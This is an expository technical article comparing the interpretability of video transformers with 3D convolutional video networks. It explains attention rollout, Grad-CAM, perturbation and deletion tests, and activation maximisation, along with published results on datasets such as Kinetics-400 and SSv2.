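# Interpretability of video transformers compared with convolutional video networks

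## How the two kinds of network process a video

Most neural networks that recognise what happens in a video are one of two kinds. A 3D convolutional network (3D CNN) slides small filters over the height, width and time of a clip, so each layer combines only neighbouring positions and frames. A video transformer cuts the clip into patches and combines information across them through self-attention, which can relate any patch to any other in one step. Convolutional networks came first. Karim and Wildes recount in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) that computer vision research has since moved towards transformers, and that methods for interpreting them have followed.

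Interpretability means working out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and which of them its output depends on. Unlike still images, video also raises the question of whether the network uses motion. A network that labels a clip "opening a bottle" may respond to the movement of a hand or only to the presence of a bottle, and its accuracy can be the same either way. It is hard to establish whether convolutional and attention-based networks tend to differ in this, partly because they hold their intermediate results in different forms. A single clip of 16 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, is enough to show how these forms differ. It contains about 2.4 million numbers.

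### The clip in a 3D CNN

The basic operation is a weighted sum over a small block of the clip. With filters of 3 by 3 by 3 (three frames, three rows, three columns), the output of filter $j$ at frame $t$, row $h$ and column $w$ is

$$y_j(t,h,w) = b_j + \sum_{c}\ \sum_{\tau,\eta,\omega=-1}^{1} W_j(c,\tau,\eta,\omega)\; x_c(t+\tau,\,h+\eta,\,w+\omega)$$

where $x_c$ is channel $c$ of the input (red, green or blue in the first layer), $W_j$ holds the filter's weights and $b_j$ is a constant. A first-layer filter has 3 × 27 = 81 weights and applies the same 81 at every position in every frame. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed whatever the clip. A simple non-linear function follows, often one that turns negative values into zero. Computed over the whole clip, the output of one filter is a channel: a map of 16 × 224 × 224 values, high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. If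 the first layer has 64 filters, each filter in the next layer sums over 64 such maps.

The weights along the time axis let a filter detect changes between frames. For example, a filter with −1 on the earlier frame and +1 on the later one gives zero for a still scene and a large value where something brightens. By contrast, as Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) noted in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, a two-dimensional filter applied to a stack of frames outputs a single image, so there is no time axis after the first layer. They trained small networks on UCF101, a dataset of 101 action classes, with filters one, three, five or seven frames deep. The one-frame filters performed clearly worst, and the three-frame filters performed best.

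If no layer skips positions, each layer of 3 by 3 by 3 filters lets a unit (one value in a channel) depend on one more frame in each direction, so after n layers it depends on n frames either way. A unit in the middle of a 16-frame clip needs 8 layers before it can depend on every frame, and a unit at the first frame needs 15. Across the image, a unit at the centre would need 112 layers to depend on the far edge. Even a frame within range may have little influence. Along the time axis, 1,107 paths through eight such layers end at the frame where they began, but only one ends eight frames later. Learned weights can make up for this, but the design favours nearby inputs.

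Real networks shrink their maps between layers, so information from distant positions combines in fewer layers. C3D, the network that Tran and colleagues built, has eight convolution layers, with 64 channels in the first and 512 in each of the last four. These are interspersed with five max-pooling layers, which replace each small block of a channel with its largest value. Every pooling layer halves height and width, and all but the first also halve time. C3D's original input was 112 by 112 pixels. At 224 by 224, the maps would shrink from 16 × 224 × 224 to 16 × 112 × 112, then 8 × 56 × 56, 4 × 28 × 28, 2 × 14 × 14 and finally 1 × 7 × 7. The middle positions first depend on all 16 frames at the fifth convolution, and every position does by the sixth. The shrinking also reduces precision, since the last maps have only one time step and one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels.

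Later 3D CNNs group their layers into stages, each a run of layers at one resolution, and some process the video at two frame rates. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best known of these, SlowFast. Its Slow pathway takes few frames and has many channels, on the reasoning that objects, colours and textures change little from moment to moment. Its Fast pathway typically takes eight times as many frames, has an eighth of the channels, and accounts for about 20% of the computation. In the paper's example, the Slow pathway takes 4 frames from a 64-frame stretch of video and the Fast pathway takes 32. If the Fast pathway took all 16 frames of the clip here, the Slow pathway would take two. The Slow pathway has filters that span several frames only in its last two stages, while the Fast pathway has them in every block and doesn't reduce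 its number of frames until the final average.

The names "Slow" and "Fast" describe what the designers intended each pathway to do. Networks whose Fast pathway received low-resolution or colourless frames still reached good accuracy, which indirectly supports the intended split. But lateral connections pass Fast features into the Slow pathway after most stages, so late Slow channels can also carry motion information. Finding out which channels do requires a separate measurement.

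### The clip in a video transformer

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) describes how its model, V-JEPA, processes this same clip. The model divides the clip into non-overlapping patches of 2 frames by 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 patches. Each patch contains 1,536 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into a vector called a token. (In the common ViT-Base size, a token has 768 channels; ViT stands for Vision Transformer, the image model that most video transformers extend.) V-JEPA carries out this step as a 3D convolution whose filters move by their own full size at each step. So a transformer of this type contains one convolution, at its input, and differs from a convolutional network after that.

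Tokens need to carry their position because attention ignores order. If the tokens are shuffled, the outputs are shuffled in the same way but otherwise unchanged. V-JEPA adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that encodes frame, row and column. TimeSformer, the model that Bertasius, Wang and Torresani introduced in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (2021), instead adds a learned vector for each position. In both models, position is part of a token's content from the start, so an analysis of the early layers should find it there.

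Now the attention step. Each token $i$ has a current vector $z_i$. After normalising it, the network multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each of length $d$. Then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad s_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, and it sets how much of token $j$'s value goes into the new vector $s_i$. For each $i$, the weights are positive and add up to one. In a convolution, the weight between two positions depends only on the offset between them, so a researcher can inspect it without a video. Attention weights are computed separately for each clip, using matrices that are fixed by training.

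A layer performs this computation several times in parallel, with separate matrices for each attention head. The four encoders that Yang, Liu and Nie examined in *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), all of the larger ViT-Large size, have 24 blocks of 16 heads, 384 heads in total. The network joins the heads' outputs for each token, multiplies them by another learned matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the vector the token already had. That addition is the residual connection. Next comes the MLP block, two linear maps with a non-linear function in between, which in ViT-Base widens the 768 channels to 3,072 and brings them back down. It too adds its output to the token:

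$$z'_i = z_i + W_O\,[\,s_i^{1};\dots;s_i^{A}\,], \qquad z_i^{\text{new}} = z'_i + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_i))$$

with $A$ the number of heads and LN the normalisation. The MLP block handles each token separately, so it cannot move anything from one place or moment to another; only attention does that. A 3D filter mixes places and mixes channels in the same sum. In the transformer these are separate parts, and a researcher can disable one and leave the other running.

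### Joint, divided and windowed attention

Under joint attention, every token attends to all tokens in the clip, which gives 1,568 × 1,568, or about 2.46 million, pairs per head in each layer. A single layer can connect a corner of the first frame to the opposite corner of the last, whereas a stack of plain 3 × 3 × 3 filters would need 15 layers to span the time difference alone. V-JEPA works this way, as *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024) notes. With joint attention, a ViT-Large encoder computes about 944 million attention weights for one short clip, so inspecting them all is not a practical way to interpret the model.

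Designers restricted attention to reduce computation. With $s$ positions per frame and $t$ time steps, the computation for joint attention grows as $s^2t^2$. *Time Is MattEr* (2022) gives $s^2t + st^2$ for divided attention, in which a token attends to the same position at other times and then to the other positions at its own time. Windowed attention limits each token's attention to a box around it. The three compare as follows on the grid of 8 × 14 × 14 tokens.

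| Form | What one token attends to | Pairs per head and layer | Model with this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | all 1,568 tokens | 2,458,624 | V-JEPA |
| Divided | 8 tokens along time, then 196 within its time step | 319,872 | TimeSformer |
| Windowed | 392 tokens in a box of 8 × 7 × 7 | 614,656 | Video Swin |

(TimeSformer and Video Swin cut their patches differently in practice, so their real counts differ from these.)

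Divided attention still lets information cross the whole clip within one block, but in two steps. Information at place A in the first frame passes to place A in the last frame, then to place B in the last frame. No single attention weight links the two ends, so anyone reading the attention maps has to combine two of them to recover the link. Bertasius and colleagues found the divided form slightly more accurate than the joint one, but it also had more parameters (121.4 million against 85.9 million), so the gain may not come from the pattern of attention. Their joint version ran out of memory at 32 frames. With newer hardware and training methods, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the successor to V-JEPA on clips of up to 64 frames at 384 by 384 pixels, or 18,432 tokens and about 340 million token pairs per head.

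Windowed attention comes closest to convolution. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2021) chose it in *Video Swin Transformer*, arguing that nearby pixels are more likely to be related. Their windows shift by half their size from one layer to the next to pass information between them, and the network halves height and width between its four stages, much as a CNN does. How local the attention is depends on the clip. Video Swin uses finer patches of 2 frames by 4 by 4 pixels, so 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels become 8 × 56 × 56 tokens. A window spans 8 tokens in time, which is the whole length of this clip. By the last stage only 8 × 7 × 7 tokens remain and one window covers them all, so attention is local only across the image and only in the earlier stages. With the 32 frames that Liu and colleagues normally used, it is local in time too.

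They and Bertasius and colleagues both argue that the small reach of convolution limits 3D CNNs. This is a reasonable inference from the design, but it concerns what a layer can do, and a transformer that can connect distant patches may not do so. Yang and colleagues found heads with short attention distances in video transformers whose attention is not restricted to nearby patches.

### Datasets and training

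Most of this research uses two datasets, Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2 (SSv2). Kinetics-400 has about 240,000 training videos of human actions in 400 classes, many of them recognisable from the scene or the objects alone. SSv2 has about 169,000 training videos of people doing things with objects, in 174 classes, and the label often depends on the direction or order of the movement. Bertasius and colleagues measured this difference by training TimeSformer, starting from weights learned on still images, once with attention confined to single frames and once with joint attention across frames. Both versions had the same number of parameters. The single-frame version scored 76.9% on Kinetics-400 and 36.6% on SSv2, while the joint version scored 77.4% and 58.5%. If an explanation of a Kinetics model highlights the swimming pool and ignores the swimmer's strokes, the explanation method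 may be correctly showing what the model relies on.

How a model was trained matters as much as what it was tested on. C3D, SlowFast, TimeSformer and Video Swin all learned from labels. Each network predicts a class, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct class more likely.

VideoMAE (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) is a transformer with joint attention that learns without labels by masked reconstruction. Training hides about 90% of the patches, and the network learns to predict their pixels by minimizing the squared error. The encoder processes only about 157 of the 1,568 tokens. The hidden patches are at the same image positions in every frame, because otherwise the network could copy a missing patch from the next frame. A separate decoder produces the pixels and is discarded after training.

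V-JEPA also hides most of the clip, but its target is a set of features. One encoder processes the visible patches, and a small predictor network estimates the vectors that a second encoder computes from the complete clip. For $M$ hidden patches with predicted vectors $\hat{s}_k$ and target vectors $s_k$, the loss is

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k}\lVert \hat{s}_k - s_k\rVert_1$$

An encoder that gave the same output for every video would bring the loss to zero and learn nothing. To prevent this, training sets the second encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the first's instead of adjusting them directly to reduce the loss. Predicting features is attractive because the network can leave out detail that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, an example given by Assran and colleagues. V-JEPA 2 applies the same kind of training to more than a million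 hours of video, with encoders of up to a billion parameters.

Training can affect a model's accuracy more than its architecture does. Tong and colleagues trained a ViT-Base model from scratch on SSv2 labels and got 32.6% accuracy, while the same architecture reached 69.6% after VideoMAE pre-training. Comparing a label-trained 3D CNN with a self-supervised transformer therefore changes both the architecture and the training.

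### Probes, ablations and what there is to explain

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that a researcher trains on a network's frozen features, to test whether a property can be decoded from them. Success shows that the information is there in an accessible form. It does not show that the network uses it: camera shake might be easy to decode from a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on it. (The headline scores of V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 come from an "attentive probe", which has a small attention layer and non-linear steps of its own, so they say less about what is linearly decodable.)

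Ablation tests more directly whether a network uses a component, by removing or neutralising it and measuring what changes. Yang and colleagues, for instance, replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with their average over training samples and token positions, then trained a new linear classifier on what was left. Because removing one head often changes little, they removed a random quarter of the heads at a time and repeated this 3,000 times. Even if removing a component does no harm, the network may still have been using it, because other components can take over its function.

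Both tests work on either kind of network, but the components being tested do not correspond. A channel in a 3D CNN is the output of one fixed filter, which a researcher can overlay on the video as a map. A transformer head moves content between tokens along an attention pattern that changes with every clip. It has no such map of its own, and its effect depends on the MLP blocks after it. A token has a definite place in the clip, but after a few layers its vector also contains information from other places. Transformers also have channels, and a researcher could plot one across the 8 × 14 × 14 grid, but every head and MLP block in the network adds to it, so it is not the output of any one filter.

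Tools built for one kind of network therefore often need rebuilding for the other, as Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) found repeatedly in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way of grouping features into recurring patterns, accepts only values of zero or above. CNN features usually meet this requirement, but transformer features include negative numbers, so the researchers had to switch to a variant that allows them. A common test of importance masks one pattern at a time and ranks the patterns by how much performance falls. This works for CNNs, but masking a single pattern had little effect in the transformers they studied, and they got usable rankings only by masking many at once. The transformer's patterns would have looked unimportant if they had compared both kinds of network using the CNN version of the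 test.

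## Which regions and frames a decision depends on

An attribution map gives each region or frame of a clip a number for how much it contributed to one output, usually the score of the predicted class. Researchers can calculate these numbers from quantities inside the network, such as channel activations and gradients in a 3D CNN or attention weights in a transformer. They can also alter the clip and measure how the score changes, which works on any network. All of these methods produce heat maps over the video, but what a bright patch means depends on the method.

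### Grad-CAM with a time axis

The usual tool for convolutional networks is Grad-CAM, a 2017 method for still images. It starts from a late layer and the gradient of the class score $F$, which is how much $F$ would rise if a channel's value at some position rose slightly. Averaging the gradient over positions gives each channel a weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the channels. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Video Features*, extended this to video by giving each channel a separate weight at each time step:

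$$\alpha_k(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{h,w}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_k(t,h,w)}, \qquad L(t,h,w) = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\, y_k(t,h,w)$$

Here $y_k$ is channel $k$ of the chosen layer and $Z$ is a normalising constant. If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 at some time step, and their values at one position are 4 and 5, the map's value there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. The last step enlarges the map to the size of the clip. *Saliency Tubes* (2019), an early method for 3D CNNs, uses no gradients and takes the channel weights from the classification layer.

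Enlarging a Grad-CAM map to the size of the video frames hides how coarse it is. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) applied Grad-CAM to two 3D CNNs, R3D and R(2+1)D, the second of which splits each 3D filter into an image filter and a time filter. For clips of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels, the maps had one time step and a 4 by 4 spatial grid. Each value covers 28 by 28 pixels and the whole clip, so the map can't show when anything happened. Mänttäri and colleagues worked around this in I3D, another 3D CNN, by making its early layers skip fewer frames. A 16-frame clip then kept 8 time steps at the last layer instead of 2, but this also changed the network they were explaining.

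Even then, a bright cell at the third time step shows only that a channel was active there. A late unit in a 3D CNN can depend on every frame, and the map does not show which frames caused its activity.

SmoothGrad avoids the coarse grid by taking the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. It averages this gradient over several noisy copies of the clip. The method works on both kinds of network, but its maps are grainy and hard to read.

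### Attention rollout

A transformer already has numbers that link patches to one another, so it is tempting to plot the attention weights of the last layer. By that point, though, each token contains information from many patches, and attention to a token is no longer attention to the patch it started from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer $l$, it averages the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix $\bar a^{(l)}$, then averages that with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection. Multiplying the results for all $n$ layers gives the map:

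$$M^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar a^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = M^{(n)} \cdots M^{(2)} M^{(1)}$$

Two tokens are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that in both of two layers the first token gives 80% of its attention to itself and 20% to the second token, while the second gives 40% to the first and 60% to itself. Then

$$M = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.83 & 0.17\\ 0.34 & 0.66\end{pmatrix}$$

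Rollout attributes 83% of the first token's final vector to its own patch and 17% to the other. Many transformers have an extra classification token whose final vector is the classifier's input, and in those models the attribution map is that token's row of $R$.

The rollout calculation leaves out most of the network, including the value vectors. If these are single numbers, 1 for the first token and 10 for the second, the first token's attention output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, and 2.0 of that comes from the token with only 20% of the attention. If the second value is −4 instead, the contributions are 0.8 and −0.8, so the attention step adds nothing, but rollout still gives 83% and 17%.

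The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also an assumption. If the attention output is a tenth the size of the vector it is added to, its share is about 9% rather than 50%. The calculation also leaves out the MLP blocks, which can amplify or erase attention's output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that the map is the same for every class, because the calculation doesn't use the class score.

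Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text, using a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed. At the last layer, the rank correlation between this change and attention was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared attention with input gradients, the correlations were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout can therefore improve on raw attention a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model and task. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not how the token vectors change.

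### Relevance weighted by gradients

Gradients can restore much of what rollout omits. The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues starts with a relevance of 1 at the class of interest and distributes it backwards through every layer in proportion to what each input contributed, then multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient. A simpler version came from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, who used the attention weight itself in place of its relevance. In each layer,

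$$G = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}} \left(a \odot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + G R$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign turns negative values into zero, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix.

This helps because the gradient brings the value vector back into the calculation and also reflects the later MLP blocks. Since $s_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the gradient with respect to $a_{ij}$ is $(\partial F/\partial s_i)\cdot v_j$. Multiplying by $a_{ij}$ gives the approximate effect on the class score of what token $j$ sent to token $i$. In the example with values 1 and 10, if the score is the first token's attention output, the first row of $G$ is 0.8 and 2.0. If the second value is −4 instead, the row is 0.8 and 0. The map then shows the first token's support for the class but does not show that the second token cancelled it.

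The method still passes relevance from one layer to the next through attention alone. A gradient also describes only the effect of a small change, so when a class probability is already close to 1, its gradients can be tiny even if removing the object would reduce the probability to zero. The approach does fairly well on still images. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) found attention-based maps generally more faithful than the alternatives, especially when they included gradients and several layers. Chefer and colleagues tested their rule on images and text but not on video.

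Rollout and the gradient-weighted rule need extra steps for video transformers with divided attention. On a grid of 8 × 14 × 14 tokens, a TimeSformer block has an 8 × 8 attention matrix over time for each of 196 positions, followed by a 196 × 196 matrix over space for each of 8 time steps. To apply rollout, a researcher can combine each set into one matrix over all 1,568 tokens, with zeros for pairs that can't attend to each other. The researcher can then average each of these two matrices with the identity and multiply the results. The gradient-weighted rule can likewise update $R$ twice per block.

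But rollout on a TimeSformer favors a token's own place in other frames even when attention is uniform. With 196 patches per frame and 8 frames, a patch at a different place and time gets a rollout weight of (0.5/196) × (0.5/8), or about 0.00016, after one block. The token's own place at a different time gets 197 times as much. With uniform joint attention, the two weights would be equal. A streak through time in a TimeSformer map may therefore come partly from the design of the block, though the effect fades as layers accumulate. In windowed networks such as Video Swin, the number of tokens shrinks between stages, so the matrices can't be multiplied without further steps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout for an ordinary image transformer but does not apply it to a windowed one.

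### Hiding regions and freezing frames

Perturbation methods need no access to a network's internals, so they are the obvious choice for comparing video transformers with convolutional networks. The simplest method, occlusion, covers a block of the clip and measures how far the class score falls. A moving object soon leaves a fixed block, so Uchiyama and colleagues made the blocks follow optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves between frames, and hid blocks with similar movement together. Their method took 0.7 seconds per clip on R3D, compared with 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM.

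Mänttäri and colleagues instead let an optimiser find the frames that matter. Their mask has one number $m_t$ between 0 and 1 per frame, and a value of 1 freezes the video by repeating the frame before:

$$\hat x_t = (1-m_t)\,x_t + m_t\,\hat x_{t-1}$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the mask for 300 steps to minimise

$$\lambda_1\sum_t |m_t| + \lambda_2\sum_t |m_{t+1}-m_t|^{\beta} + F(\hat x)$$

The first term keeps the mask short, the second keeps it in unbroken runs, and the third lowers the class score. The resulting mask covers roughly the shortest stretch of video that the network needs to recognize the class. A second perturbation reverses the order of the masked frames. If the mask covers frames 4 to 8, the network receives them in the order 8, 7, 6, 5, 4.

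They used Grad-CAM and these masks to compare I3D with a convolutional LSTM, a network that processes frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. They trained both from scratch on 16-frame clips from SSv2 and on 32-frame clips from KTH, a small dataset of six actions such as boxing and running. The mask and Grad-CAM results for SSv2 come from 1,575 clips in eleven classes on which the two networks performed similarly. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, cover all classes.

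| | I3D, SSv2 | LSTM, SSv2 | I3D, KTH | LSTM, KTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| F1 score, whole clip reversed | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mean mask length in frames | 6.2 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| Bright patches per frame in Grad-CAM | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 32.6 |
| Score drop from freezing minus drop from reversing | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

I3D depended on shorter stretches of video, and its maps had fewer patches, closer to the centre of the frame. The difference between the drop in score from freezing and the drop from reversing was also larger for I3D. In one hand-clapping clip, its score fell from 0.999 to 0.026 under freezing but stayed at 0.999 under reversal, which makes sense because a clap looks much the same forwards and backwards.

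Mänttäri and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the networks treat time. I3D compresses time layer by layer, so disrupting one short event can remove a feature that the classifier needs, whereas the LSTM passes on its state at every frame. They measured the difference but only inferred this cause. I3D also had 12.5 million weights to the LSTM's 1.3 million, and it scored higher in all eleven classes. The optimiser often stopped at a mask too short to bring the LSTM's score all the way down, so the true gap in mask length may be larger. On KTH, the LSTM had two layers instead of three, so its maps were finer, and that alone could split them into more patches.

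If their explanation is right, a video transformer that keeps all its time steps to the last layer should need longer masks than I3D, but they did not test any transformers.

### Deletion and insertion

A heat map can look convincing and still be wrong. One basic check is to randomise the network's weights, which should change the map. Uchiyama and colleagues did this with R3D, and their maps degraded as expected. Deletion and insertion tests go further. In deletion, a researcher removes pixels in order of their importance on the map, starting with the most important, and measures the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction removed. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0 in a straight line over the first 20% of pixels, the area is 0.09. If the fall is spread over the whole clip, the area is 0.45, so lower is better. In insertion, the researcher starts with a blank or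 blurred clip and restores pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better.

The deletion and insertion tests often disagree. For R3D on UCF101, SmoothGrad had the best deletion score of six methods (0.058) but the worst insertion score (0.357), while Grad-CAM had the worst deletion score (0.206) and nearly the best insertion score (0.632). Removing scattered pixels disrupts the prediction a lot, but restoring them doesn't bring back a recognisable object. Uchiyama and colleagues ranked the methods by a single score, the insertion score minus the deletion score, but this doesn't show which test is more reliable.

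Recent papers disagree on whether to rely on deletion or insertion tests. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, rely mainly on deletion because insertion favours large masks. They prove this for an idealised case in which two masks rank pixels in the same order and the larger one includes further useful pixels, so its curve keeps rising for longer. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), a study of images, relies mainly on insertion because removing pixels can produce inputs unlike anything in training, and the score may then fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the removed pixels mattered. Both objections are reasonable, so a win on only one of the tests is weak evidence. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* adds that such scores depend on the order of removal and can fail to expose a random map.

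Masking or reordering frames can give a network unfamiliar inputs that are specific to video. If an object moves 2 pixels per frame and a mask freezes five frames, the object stands still and then jumps 12 pixels. A filter that responds to change between frames outputs nothing during the freeze and then spikes, and the class score may fall because of the spike. A mask value between 0 and 1 blends frames and leaves ghost images, while shuffling frames creates movements that never happened. Vasu and colleagues blur regions instead of blanking them, and they replace each discarded frame with an exact copy of the nearest kept one, which avoids ghost images but still leaves jumps.

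With a transformer, researchers can also leave tokens out. *READ* (2026), which studies a third kind of network that scans tokens in sequence, scores its maps once with the removed regions set to the clip's average and once with only the remaining tokens. VideoMAE's encoder processed about a tenth of the patches during pre-training, so inputs with missing tokens should be closer to its training inputs than those with grey ones. A 3D CNN needs a value at every position, so researchers can't leave regions out. The same deletion test may therefore produce inputs that differ more from one network's training data than from the other's, which makes their absolute scores hard to compare.

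### Scores on both kinds of network

Uchiyama and colleagues did score the same methods on a 3D CNN and a transformer, using ten videos from each Kinetics-400 class. Each cell below gives the deletion area, the insertion area and the reported difference. (The table leaves out one method whose published figures are identical for both networks, probably by mistake.)

| Method | SlowFast | TimeSformer |
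|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.146 / 0.186 / 0.040 | 0.162 / 0.233 / 0.071 |
| Occlusion with fixed blocks | 0.167 / 0.214 / 0.047 | 0.260 / 0.263 / 0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.041 / 0.101 / 0.060 | 0.109 / 0.184 / 0.075 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.186 / 0.229 / 0.043 |
| Occlusion with moving blocks | 0.121 / 0.197 / 0.076 | 0.150 / 0.218 / 0.069 |
| Moving blocks, gradient approximation | 0.119 / 0.205 / 0.086 | 0.141 / 0.213 / 0.072 |

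The ranking of methods depends on the network. Grad-CAM comes last on SlowFast but is within 0.004 of the best method on TimeSformer, where rollout beats only the fixed blocks. SlowFast received 32 frames and TimeSformer 8, so comparing their scores reveals little about which network is easier to explain.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat this with a 3D CNN and a transformer on ordinary video. Vasu and colleagues come closest. They compare TimeSformer with TSM, a convolutional network that applies two-dimensional filters to each frame and shifts some channels between neighbouring frames. For each 8-frame clip, they optimise one mask to show where the evidence is and another to show when it occurs. They used SSv2 and two datasets of first-person kitchen videos, EGTEA Gaze+ and EPIC-Kitchens-55. Each table cell gives TSM first and TimeSformer second.

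| | EGTEA Gaze+ | EPIC-Kitchens-55 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area, blurring regions | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.10 |
| Deletion area, freezing frames | 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.21 / 0.25 | 0.11 / 0.32 |
| Predictions changed by freezing the selected frames | 82% / 65% | 62% / 29% | 62% / 42% |
| Frames selected | 37.9% / 33.6% | 24.5% / 27.6% | 22.1% / 26.2% |

On all three datasets, freezing the selected frames did more damage to TSM, while blurring the selected regions gave TimeSformer the lower area. The areas also depend on how confident each network was at the start, and the masks may have found the important frames more often in TSM, so these results don't establish that the convolutional network relies more on motion. On SSv2, keeping only the selected frames preserved 13% of TSM's predictions and 41% of TimeSformer's, so the masks missed much of the evidence there. Vasu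 and colleagues set out to compare explanation methods, and the difference between the networks is an inference from their figures.

*Kinematic Causal Attribution* (2026) scores several attribution methods on videos made of 3D points instead of pixels, using 40 clips and three networks. Attention maps do not exist for PSTNet, a convolutional network, but the other methods ranked similarly on it and on P4Transformer. Every informative method put more weight on the moving parts in P4Transformer than in PSTNet. A network can depend on a moving arm for its shape as well as its movement, and a map of where the evidence lies does not separate the two, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the TSM result, though it seems to.

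## What individual units respond to

Researchers can study individual channels to find out whether a network responds to an object's shape or its movement, which attribution maps don't show. The easiest way is to collect the clips that produce a channel's highest values, but those clips usually have many features in common, and any of them could be the cause. Activation maximisation instead constructs an input from scratch to make the channel's value as high as possible.

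### Activation maximisation

The procedure starts from random noise and leaves the network's weights fixed. A forward pass gives the channel's values at all positions, and backpropagation gives the gradient of their sum with respect to every input value. Adding a small multiple of this gradient to the input raises the response a little. After many repetitions the input drives the channel strongly, but without constraints it rarely looks like natural video. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, therefore added penalties:

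$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{1}{\rho^2\,\hat a_c}\sum_{t,h,w} y_c(t,h,w) \;-\; \lambda_B R_B(x) \;-\; \lambda_{TV} R_{TV}(x)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen channel, $\rho$ is the size of the input region that one of its values depends on, and $\hat a_c$ is the channel's largest response on a set of real clips. $R_B$ penalises extreme input values. $R_{TV}$ penalises rough change, with separate weights for space ($\kappa$) and time ($\chi$):

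$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum \left[\kappa\left((\Delta_w x)^2 + (\Delta_h x)^2\right) + \chi\,(\Delta_t x)^2\right]$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between neighbouring values. Suppose one input value alternates between −1 and 1 over ten frames. It changes by 2 nine times, so its squared changes add up to 36. If it rises from −1 to 1 in nine equal steps, they add up to 0.44. With $\chi = 10$ the penalties are 360 and 4.4, so the rapid alternation survives only if it raises the response a great deal. With $\chi = 0$ both are free. Running the optimisation at $\chi$ = 10, 5, 1 and 0 gives a series of inputs for the same channel, from slow to fast.

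The networks in this study have two streams of convolutions, a design from *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2014). One stream processes still frames and the other optical flow, so the optimisation produces a colour image and a short film of flow. The time penalty acts on the flow, so "slow" and "fast" are slightly loose terms. A small shape that crosses the frame quickly gets a high penalty because it changes the flow at each point, while a steady flow over the whole frame gets none, whatever its speed.

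### Channels in two-stream networks

The main model was built on VGG-16, a still-image network, and trained on the labels of UCF101. One channel in the last convolution layer, where the model combines its two streams, seems to respond to billiards. Its preferred image contains blobs of different colours, and its preferred flow at high $\chi$ shows round shapes moving in straight lines. At $\chi = 0$, the flow bursts outwards in several directions, like balls scattering when the cue ball hits them.

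The preferred image also changed, although its own penalty stayed the same. It now showed a dark dot with skin-coloured surroundings, possibly a head. Feichtenhofer and colleagues take this as a sign that the channel responds to particular combinations of appearance and motion. A different random start could also change the image, so several runs at each setting would strengthen the evidence.

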